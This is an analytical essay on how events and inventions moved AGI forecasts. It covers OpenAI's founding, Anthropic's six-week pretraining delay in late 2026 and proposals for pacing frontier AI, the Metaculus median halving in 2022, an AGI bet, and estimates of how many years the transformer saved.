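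The estimate of three to seven years is for a chatbot, and whether it also applies to AGI depends on what limits progress toward AGI. If AGI requires a series of insights, reaching one early brings the rest forward, and the full estimate applies. If AGI requires computing to become cheap enough, OpenAI only made the intermediate stages arrive earlier. The critic who made the estimate considered both extremes unrealistic but thought the first was closer to the truth. Spending since 2023 suggests that progress also depends on how many chips companies are willing to buy, which OpenAI very probably affected.

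Even if the delay carries over in full, OpenAI cut the wait by between a sixth and a third, not by half. Late in 2026 the Metaculus median for AGI was April 2030, a little over 14 years after OpenAI's founding. Adding the delay of three to seven years gives a wait of about 17 to 21 years without OpenAI. Halving the wait would have required saving 14 years. The true reduction is probably toward the low end of the range or below it, since Google was already working on chatbots and computing was becoming cheaper.

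### What the founding told forecasters

OpenAI's announcement in 2015 gave forecasters little reason to revise an AGI date. Recent progress in deep learning had encouraged the founders, but that progress was public, and the likelihood ratio was close to 1 for the same reason as with Carmack's announcement. OpenAI was a non-profit that planned to spend a small part of $1 billion over several years, so its direct effect on the field was modest. It had no product, so Google's managers had no commercial reason to respond.

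The large effect depended on later decisions that nobody could have predicted from the announcement. OpenAI had to choose to work on language models, find a way to pay for them and release a chatbot that people liked. By January 2023, it was describing itself as a "capped-profit company" controlled by a non-profit (OpenAI, 2023), a structure that let it raise money from investors such as Microsoft. If a forecaster in 2015 had given a 5% chance to a sequence of events that would bring AGI forward by five years, that would have shortened the expected wait by only three months.

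Most of the revision should have come later, as the results arrived. In 2020, GPT-3 gave anyone who followed the field strong evidence that scaling worked. Specialists learned much less from ChatGPT about what AI could do, but its popularity surprised almost everyone, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Google's managers already knew what language models could do because they had LaMDA, and they declared a code red only after the public had started using a competitor's model.

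## Anthropic's six-week training delay, November 2026

If one company can bring AGI closer by entering the field or releasing a popular product, a leading company should be able to delay it by slowing down. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A day later, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days.

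### What Anthropic delayed

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Developers then teach it to follow instructions and carry out long tasks, a stage called post-training. Anthropic delayed pretraining for one model and continued its smaller-scale research. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers keep the models they already use.

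Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more powerful.

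*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His reason concerns Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. A six-week delay could halve a company's three-month lead and still make almost no difference to when the first company reaches AGI.

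Some readers wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone at the company would expose it. Outsiders can't easily settle this because they don't know what Anthropic's schedule would have been without the delay.

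### How six weeks shrink to two or three days

The estimate of two to three days, about 5–7% of six weeks, appears in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. It comes from the project's modeling of AI takeoff, the period in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. Lifland attributes the small effect to Anthropic delaying a training run while continuing its research and development.

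Because of the late start, Anthropic's next model arrives about six weeks late. In the meantime, researchers keep working with the current models, which they can still improve through post-training, and keep finding more efficient training methods. When pretraining begins in January, they can use what they have learned since November, so the new model should be better than the one Anthropic would have trained on the original schedule. If AI reaches a dangerous level some time after that, Anthropic will have made up most of the lost time.

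Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) described this kind of catching up in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, published the day after Lifland's post. They call the stock of unused methods an overhang. A company that stopped observing a limit on pretraining could grow very quickly for a while and perhaps return to something close to its original trend. Hypothetically, if better methods doubled training efficiency every six months, six weeks of research would make the January run about 17% more efficient.

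A formula much simpler than the project's model shows why it matters so much that research continues. Suppose the next model would let researchers work faster than the current one does by a fraction a, and that it arrives D days late. They work at the old speed for those D days, then make up the lost work at the new speed, so

final delay = D × a / (1 + a)

| Gain in research speed from the next model | Final delay if the model is 42 days late |
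|---|---|
| 5% | 2 days |
| 8% | 3 days |
| 25% | 8 days |
| 100% | 3 weeks |

Lifland's figure matches a gain of 5–8%, though the project's model is more complicated and he may not be assuming a gain of that size. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, it would have lost the full 42 days. Continuing the research, which lets the company catch up, therefore saves about 40 of those days. The remaining delay depends mainly on how much more useful the next model is than the current one.

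The delay's effect also depends on whether AI needs better pretraining to become dangerous. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could fully automate AI research. In that case, the delay might not affect that milestone. At the other extreme, if every future model has to wait for the one before it and better methods can't make up the lost time, the milestone would arrive a full six weeks later.

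According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants the world to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040, so a low estimate for a voluntary measure supports its case for stronger ones. But Lifland also says that the model probably underestimates the delay slightly, and he rates Anthropic's 14-day wait more highly. He predicts that adopting the wait throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

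The wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay, but it would apply to every new model and directly slow the use of AI to improve AI. Even so, research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's.

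### What competitors do in the meantime

AGI arrives when the first company builds it. If Anthropic had been on course to finish ten days ahead of OpenAI, a six-week slip would postpone AGI by only ten days. If OpenAI had been ahead, the slip would make no difference. The entrant formula from Carmack's case also limits the effect of a delay at one company. If a company with 30% of the world's discovery rate stopped all work for six weeks, the discovery would come only about 13 days later on average.

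Anthropic's delay should matter more than a delay at most other companies because Anthropic was probably ahead. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that it was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors don't seem to have worried that the delay would end its lead. Parekh (2026) relays in *AI* a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although investors may have been reacting to other parts of Amodei's plan.

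Rivals might respond by working harder, since the leader's delay gives them a better chance of winning, or they might ease off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's push toward superintelligence induces other companies to race too. If he is right, a slower Anthropic should reduce some of the pressure on them.

Chinese companies could slow down without meaning to. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower progress in American laboratories would leave Chinese developers with weaker models to steal or to distill. Distilling means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's tighter security and its pause in releases could slow Chinese developers somewhat even if the pretraining delay does not.

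### Imitation and coordinated pacing

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic. His "Race to the Top" theory is that a company can make responsible practices attractive to its competitors. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

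His recent example is Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. A White House accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than falling six weeks behind, so imitation of that step is weak evidence that companies will copy the delay. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier AI development as a whole.

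Even if every leading company copied the pretraining delay exactly, the effect might not be very large. Rivals could no longer overtake Anthropic during the six weeks, but all of them would continue their research and catch up afterward. A much longer delay would require companies to agree to limit the research itself.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on capabilities research, with independent auditors checking the figures. In its illustrative example, a company starts at 64%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI improves itself, by a year. That is more than 100 times the effect of Anthropic's pretraining delay.

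Amodei's own proposal for legislation includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The published estimates use different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days (Lifland) | dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 4 weeks (Lifland) | automation of nearly all white-collar work |
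| 60–90-day wait | 3.5–5 months (Lifland) | automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) | superintelligence |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | about a year (Larsen and Dean) | the intelligence explosion |

Gould and Bostock note that Amodei wrote in September about the benefits of gaining "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. They conclude that his waiting period would not gain that much time. Companies could adopt both a waiting period and a cap on AI R&D compute. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors this combination because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has longer-lasting benefits.

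It is unclear how long the United States could keep this up alone. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6–12 months behind American ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the country has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage that becomes more valuable as AI takes over research. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, which he thinks would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much time is needed to make AI safe, and a year might satisfy Amodei but not Lifland.

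### How other companies responded

According to Karpf, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had both responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Neither response committed a company to delaying a model. OpenAI had also said, in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world would at some point need to pace AI development.

By 2 December, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models that predict text better than an agreed level until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that companies could game the measure and would still build up an overhang. OpenAI might have made the proposal even without Anthropic's delay.

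Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down. No rival seems to have announced a matching delay in the first days of December. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post said that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to its main competitor, which would make the delay easier to accept and harder to describe as a unilateral sacrifice.

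### What the delay told forecasters

The delay has little direct effect on an AGI forecast. The Metaculus median of 15 April 2030 was about 1,230 days after Amodei's announcement, so the full six weeks would lengthen that wait by 3.4%, and two to three days would lengthen it by about 0.2%.

The announcement is probably evidence that AGI will arrive sooner. If the chance of AGI is constant from year to year, a likelihood ratio of 1.003 is enough to move the median two or three days earlier and cancel a delay of that length. A ratio of 1.05 would cancel a delay of the full six weeks. Anthropic had more reason to slow down if it expected very powerful AI soon, and Amodei had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

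The ratio shouldn't be far above 1, because forecasters could already have read the employees' statement in July and that essay in September. Anthropic also had other reasons to make the announcement, such as showing legislators that its proposals were workable. But a forecaster who had missed those warnings should probably have moved their AGI date earlier on hearing that Anthropic was slowing down.

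## The crowd forecast that halved in spring 2022

The clearest recorded halving of an AGI timeline happened on Metaculus in April 2022. At the start of the month, the median forecast put the first "weakly general" AI system about 20 years away. By 21 April, the wait had fallen to just under ten years. The main news in that time was a few research papers and a very pessimistic blog post. No company had entered the field or changed its plans.

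### The easier Metaculus question

The question comes from Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, and the full wording survives in a copy, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). A single system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which involves working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
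- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Developers can't just bundle four programs together. The system has to be unified enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress in the game. Developers don't have to demonstrate that the system can pass. A confident and credible statement that it could is enough. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote.

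Solving the forecast question's four tasks falls far short of matching people across most cognitive work. In the comments on Leong (2022), *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, Ryan Carey warned that AI had already almost solved the four tasks, and that a system that solved them all still couldn't automate all human work.

### From 20 years to five

Leong noticed the fall on 12 April. Scott Alexander discussed it six days later on his blog, in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). Another blogger read Alexander's post, wrote *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) and kept adding new readings until December.

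| Date of reading | Median date | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | about 12 | comment on Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | about 26 | comment on Leong |
| early April 2022 | about 2042 | about 20 | Leong |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | about 14 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | about 11 | Alexander |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | 9.8 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
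| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | 6.6 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | 4.9 | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 2023 | January 2026 | under 3 | The Decoder |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | 1.6 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 | Metaculus |
| second half of 2026 | September 2027 | about 1 | Metaculus |

The crowd's predicted wait for AGI halved in April 2022 and halved again by December. The passage of time accounted for less than eight months of the second drop, and the rest came from the median predicted date moving more than four years earlier.

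The latest median, 3 September 2027, is within two months of the median from December 2022. If it is about right, the forecasters of 2022 were right to move their date earlier, but their April median was still more than four years too late, and the old date of 2042 was about 15 years too late. The latest median is only a later forecast from the same website, and the question is still open, but the later forecasters had four more years of evidence.

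The forecasters of 2023 chose too early a date, since January 2026 passed without a qualifying announcement. That isn't a serious error for a date they considered as likely as not. But expecting the forecast to keep falling at the same speed would have been a mistake. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a LessWrong post from 2023, includes a line fitted to the medians for Barnett's harder question. Those medians had been falling by 5.5 years per year, and simply extending the line gave AGI in October 2025. A second fit, using only forecasts from 2022 onward, gave Halloween 2023.

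The median for the easier question moved to a later date during 2025 and early 2026, possibly because one of its four tests involves the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reporting that different OpenAI models had met the other three tests, leaving only the game. The date therefore depends partly on whether a developer chooses to test a general system on it.

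### Alexander's puzzle

Alexander linked the April fall to three advances. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced pictures from written descriptions. PaLM was Google's new language model. DeepMind's Chinchilla came with a paper suggesting that developers had been training language models inefficiently and that a small change would give better results for the same computing power.

He found all this impressive but didn't think it was a bigger step than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E. He called it "just weird" that the crowd had "used up half our remaining AI timeline" on these papers, when four or five things in the past decade had seemed as exciting.

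His puzzle can be put in numbers. Four or five such advances in a decade is roughly one every two years, and if they come at random there is about a 60% chance of at least one in any two-year period. Suppose that an advance like this takes a forecaster's expected wait from 20 years to 10. Two years without one must then take it to 35, because

20 = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 35

Between August 2020 and October 2021, the crowd's median forecast had moved from 12 years away to 26. One commenter on Leong's post wondered whether the lack of a GPT-4 announcement had caused the rise. But a commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post recalled a great deal of important research in 2021 showing that larger models kept improving.

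The rise before April 2022 is at least as hard to explain as the fall. The median date on Metaculus was 2032 in August 2020 and 2032 again on 21 April 2022. Alexander made a similar point, noting that the forecast had stood at 2033 in 2020 before drifting later. The new papers may have prompted the crowd to correct an earlier mistake.

The papers were real evidence, though some were more relevant than others. PaLM was relevant to the tests involving language and mathematics, and Chinchilla suggested that later models would improve faster than people had assumed. DALL-E 2 had little to do with any of the four tests, so it could only have mattered as a sign of general progress.

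### Gato and the wording of the question

On 12 May 2022, DeepMind announced Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. According to RTInsights' *Is Gato the Generalist AI We've Been Waiting For (or Fearing)?*, the median forecast dropped from June 2033 to January 2027. If so, the predicted wait fell from 11 years to under five, a larger proportional cut than in April. By 19 June the median was back at January 2029.

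Gato came too late to explain the April fall, but it is a good explanation for a further fall because it closely matched the question's wording. David Johnston, one of the forecasters, described his reasoning in the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system, so he thought AI might be capable of all four tests long before a single system passed them. Gato removed most of that doubt, and he moved his date to 2026.

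That was a sensible response to the Metaculus question. It is much weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do most cognitive work, because Johnston's doubt had been about what researchers would choose to build. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, thought that forecasters should have changed their forecasts earlier, since Gato only combined components that other researchers had published in the previous few years. In *gato as the dawn of early agi* (2022), a machine-learning practitioner complained that Gato added an extra step to things one could already do equally well without it.

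### Yudkowsky's post and information cascades

Early in April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong. He had spent his career trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, but by then he expected dangerous AI fairly soon and thought it would probably kill everyone.

According to Alexander, the post contained nothing new about timelines, but its emotional framing affected readers much more than earlier warnings had. Many people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong, and an earlier debate there between Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points. Alexander worried about an information cascade but didn't claim to know whether one had happened.

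In an information cascade, people make judgments one after another, and each can see what the others concluded but not why. Suppose each forecaster has one private clue about whether AGI is near or far, and each clue is right 70% of the time. The first forecaster follows her clue and says "near". The second also has a "near" clue and agrees. The third has a "far" clue, but she infers that the first two had "near" clues. Two clues outweigh one, so she says "near" as well. Everyone after her is in the same position and also says "near", whatever their own clue.

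A hundred forecasters could agree in this way based on only two clues. Nobody has reasoned badly, but their agreement justifies only about 84% confidence because the other 98 opinions add no information. If all 100 had reported their own clues, the group would almost certainly have found the right answer.

A full cascade is less likely on Metaculus, where people enter whole probability distributions and often explain them in comments. A milder version is possible if forecasters count the crowd's movement as additional evidence. Say that some new papers justify moving a date five years earlier, and that everyone also moves half a year for each year the crowd has moved. The total is then

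5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 years

Deference doesn't always have this effect. A forecaster who averages their own estimate with the crowd's will move more slowly than they otherwise would. Johnston said he tended to "defer somewhat to the community", but his estimate had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, so deferring probably held him back.

Cascades are also fragile, because a little good evidence can overturn an agreement that rests on two clues. The median for weakly general AI kept falling through the rest of 2022, which counts against a pure cascade. Barnett's harder question looks more like one. Another commenter on Jotto999's post listed forecasts, apparently for that question, that went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September. It's hard to think of AI news that summer that would justify adding seven years.

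Yudkowsky said that the April evidence hadn't changed his view at all. He mocked people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", which would be a fault in a forecaster. One of his defenders suggested that he had already taken the success of deep learning into account in 2016, after a DeepMind program beat a champion at Go. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had never published a probability distribution, so nobody could check whether his forecasts were better. Another commenter pointed out that it was easy to predict another five-year fall within three years, and gave an 85% chance to a five-year rise in the same period, and both predictions came true.

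### Seventy new forecasters

The median can also move because different people are forecasting. Basil Halperin, commenting on Leong's post, noted that the question had gone from 284 to 354 forecasters in a month. Another commenter counted about 60 new forecasters in a few days and suspected that the papers, the panic on LessWrong and publicity from Alexander's blog had brought them in.

Metaculus gives newer predictions more weight, so these arrivals matter a great deal. If it used its present formula in 2022, and if none of the 284 earlier forecasters had changed their predictions that month, the 70 newcomers would have had about seven-eighths of the total weight and almost entirely determined the median. Some of the earlier forecasters must have updated too, so the newcomers' true share was smaller.

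Halperin wanted to separate the newcomers' forecasts from revisions by people who had already forecast, but nobody in the discussion had the data. Newcomers who had read the papers may have been better informed than people who last visited in 2020. But people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to visit during a burst of excitement, so the new median may have overstated how far opinion had moved.

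The new papers probably explain why the median moved earlier, and the influx of newcomers probably explains much of why it moved so quickly. Yudkowsky's post may have helped bring those people in, but it doesn't explain well why the median kept falling for the rest of the year.

### The alarm and its retraction

Some people wanted to act on the papers at once. *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) appeared on LessWrong about a week into April, addressed to the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The author thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and wanted a campaign among AI researchers for limits on computing power.

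Commenters objected that the post had no real plan and that a botched alarm could lead governments to pass hasty, poorly targeted laws. One suggested that announcements tend to cluster before major AI conferences, which would make a busy week weaker evidence of acceleration, but another couldn't find a conference deadline that matched the timing.

On 10 April the author retracted the call for an alarm, describing the post as "rash and ill-conceived", but stood by the probability of roughly human-level AI. The retraction was mainly about how to respond, so it is no evidence that the forecast was wrong. The three-to-seven-year window runs from April 2025 to April 2029 and is still open.

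### The bet against short timelines

The day before the retraction, Matthew Barnett, who wrote the harder Metaculus question, and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against the alarm. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022) listed seven milestones and offered a bet that AI would reach no more than one of them. Takers could choose even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3 to 1 odds in Barnett and Besiroglu's favor with a deadline of 1 January 2030. Barnett later went through the list and explained what he had got wrong.

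| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | random guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| a training run using over 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | they would easily lose this one if computing kept doubling every six months |
| over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | about 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
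| over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | incorrect programs could pass |
| a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | probably easier than he had believed |
| a robot that washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed | he still thought they were right |
| a self-driving Tesla with under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | the technology was already quite good, and most people drive further than this in a lifetime |

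Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 version, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, staking $1,500 against $500.

The 2030 bet barely contradicted the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu would lose $500 or win $1,500, so they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose that bet. The alarm's author had given a chance of just over 30% to something much more drastic than two milestones from this list. A LessWrong moderator pointed out that someone could agree with that estimate and still turn down both bets.

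Short-timeline forecasters had other reasons to decline the bet. Helm-Burger could earn at most a 33% return on his $1,500 over nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year. Money is also worth less to someone who expects a catastrophe before the bet pays out. The small number of takers therefore isn't strong evidence that LessWrong's readers didn't believe in short timelines.

Barnett's confidence fell within months. After a big jump in the best MATH score in mid-2022, he gave himself about a 50% chance of winning the 2026 version and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 version. In November he thought he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. About three years after the offer, AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones but not the dishwashing or driving milestones.

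### How much the concessions say about AGI

The concessions show that AI was improving on written tests much faster than two well-informed skeptics had expected, and that the tests they had chosen were easier than they realized. Barnett emphasized the second point. The previous best score on MATH, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. When he finally read the problems, he was surprised more by how easy the test was than by how good language models were at mathematics.

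Losing did not commit Barnett to the alarm's forecast of three to seven years, although a commenter argued that he should now accept it. AI could reach two milestones whether or not AGI was close. Suppose the chance of reaching them by 2026 was 95% if the alarm was right and 60% if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which raises a 30% belief in the alarm to 40%. If the milestones had been harder, with only a 20% chance of being reached if the alarm was wrong, the same result would have raised that belief to 67%.

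Barnett revised his dates by very different amounts for different kinds of AI. After conceding, he said that over the previous two years his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. Counted from when he held each view, the wait for the second kind fell from about 49 years to 24, so it also halved.

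He kept the two apart because he expected a long delay between impressive software and a transformed world, caused by regulation or war, for example. In his December 2022 post *Updating my AI timelines*, he had allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong about AI. Without those allowances, he was inclined to bet weakly on transformative AI before 2039.

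## How many years the transformer saved

In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus moved their predicted date for AGI about ten years earlier after a handful of papers came out. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is the best-studied example of how much progress one invention can bring. It saved between ten months and about four years, depending on the method of measurement.

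### What it replaced

Before 2017, most neural language models were recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a fixed-size summary after each word. By the end of a long passage, the summary has lost much of the beginning. The network also can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so it makes poor use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

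A transformer keeps all the earlier words available. For each word, a mechanism called attention weighs the others by relevance and draws information from them. During training, the network can process every word of a passage at once. This let developers use far more computing power for training, and the results kept improving as they did.

### Converting an invention into computing power

Researchers measure inventions like this by their compute-equivalent gain. If the old design needs 100 units of computing power to reach a certain score and the new one needs 10, the gain is tenfold. Effective compute is the computing power developers use multiplied by all such gains.

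Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated these gains from the historical record. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula of this form:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the error measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, and used the rate of that increase to estimate algorithmic progress. They found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the computing power needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, while the computing power developers actually used grew about a million-fold.

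The transformer's effect was isolated by letting the formula give transformers a proportionally lower error than other designs. The estimated gain was 7.2-fold, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 46, which equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress. But computing power was also growing about fourfold a year, so effective compute was growing nearly 11-fold a year. At that rate, a 7.2-fold gain takes only ten months.

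The historical record is a poor substitute for an experiment because better methods and bigger budgets arrived together. Ho and colleagues also never observed a gain of 22,000 between two models in their data. Their formula gives the transformer almost the same advantage in small and large models, which later experiments contradict.

### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both designs themselves, using models of up to 29 million parameters. They also took a modern transformer and removed its later improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements were worth less than a factor of two each. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

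The transformer's advantage grew when both designs got more computing power, C. Measured above the minimum that no model can beat, the errors fell as follows:

LSTM error ∝ C^−0.067

transformer error ∝ C^−0.093

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the LSTM's error by 14% and the transformer's by 19%. When the two errors are set equal, the compute-equivalent gain grows roughly as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute budget, so the gain nearly doubles each time that budget rises tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to real training budgets and estimated a gain of about 77 at 2017 budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets.

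The 2023 budgets are many thousands of times larger than the ones in the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, their estimate of 3,360 for all inventions together ranged from 485 to 35,860. A less careful version of the same check gave a range from 17 to over two million. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is much firmer than the figure of 352.

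Researchers disagree about how exceptional the transformer was. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), credits most efficiency gains to many small changes. Gundlach and colleagues measured progress in multiples of computing power and attribute 72% of the progress they could account for to the transformer alone.

A later experiment gives Gundlach and colleagues some support. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares public transformer training recipes from 2019 and 2025. At a small scale, six years of changes to the model brought a gain of only 3.7, while better training data brought a gain of 12. So later design changes seem to have been worth much less than the transformer, although small changes to the data may have added up to a great deal. The post also notes that much of the work on models made larger training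 runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure.

A gain that grows with scale is hard to recognize when it is new. A researcher who tested the transformer only on tiny models would have seen a useful improvement but could easily have missed how valuable it would become. Forecasters therefore have good reason to wait for large-scale results before revising their forecasts substantially.

### From a gain to a number of years

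Suppose that AGI arrives when effective compute reaches some fixed level, and that effective compute grows by a factor g each year. An invention with a compute-equivalent gain of G is a level gain, a one-time jump after which growth continues at the old speed. It saves

years saved = log G / log g

With tenfold growth per year, a tenfold gain saves one year and a hundredfold gain saves two. For the transformer, the right growth rate g depends on how fast progress would have been without it. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most algorithmic progress came from the transformer, so progress without it would have depended mainly on growth in computing power, which they put at 4.1-fold a year.

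| Estimated gain from the transformer | Saved at tenfold growth a year | Saved at 4.1-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 (Ho and colleagues) | 10 months | 1.4 years |
| 77 (Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budgets) | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 352 (Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budgets) | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |

These figures compare the real world with one in which nobody ever finds the transformer. That world isn't very plausible. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM perhaps 100-fold at 2026 budgets, so researchers could hardly have kept missing it.

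If another laboratory had found the transformer in 2020, language models would have been worse for three years. After that, developers would have trained the same transformers on the same chips, and the date of AGI might hardly have changed. The same kind of catching up shrinks Anthropic's six-week delay to a few days. A lasting difference would have to come from side effects, such as investment arriving later because nobody had seen GPT-3 in 2020.

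### What it takes to halve the wait

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips improve about 1.5-fold for the same money, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product, rounded down, is tenfold growth in effective compute per year, or ten-billion-fold in a decade.

Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, but suppose it is ten billion times today's level. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is ten years, and a breakthrough would have to multiply effective compute by 100,000 to halve it. That is more than four times the gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for all algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023. The Chinchilla paper was part of the news behind the April 2022 fall. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change it described gives a 3.7-fold gain on 2023 budgets, which would save about seven months.

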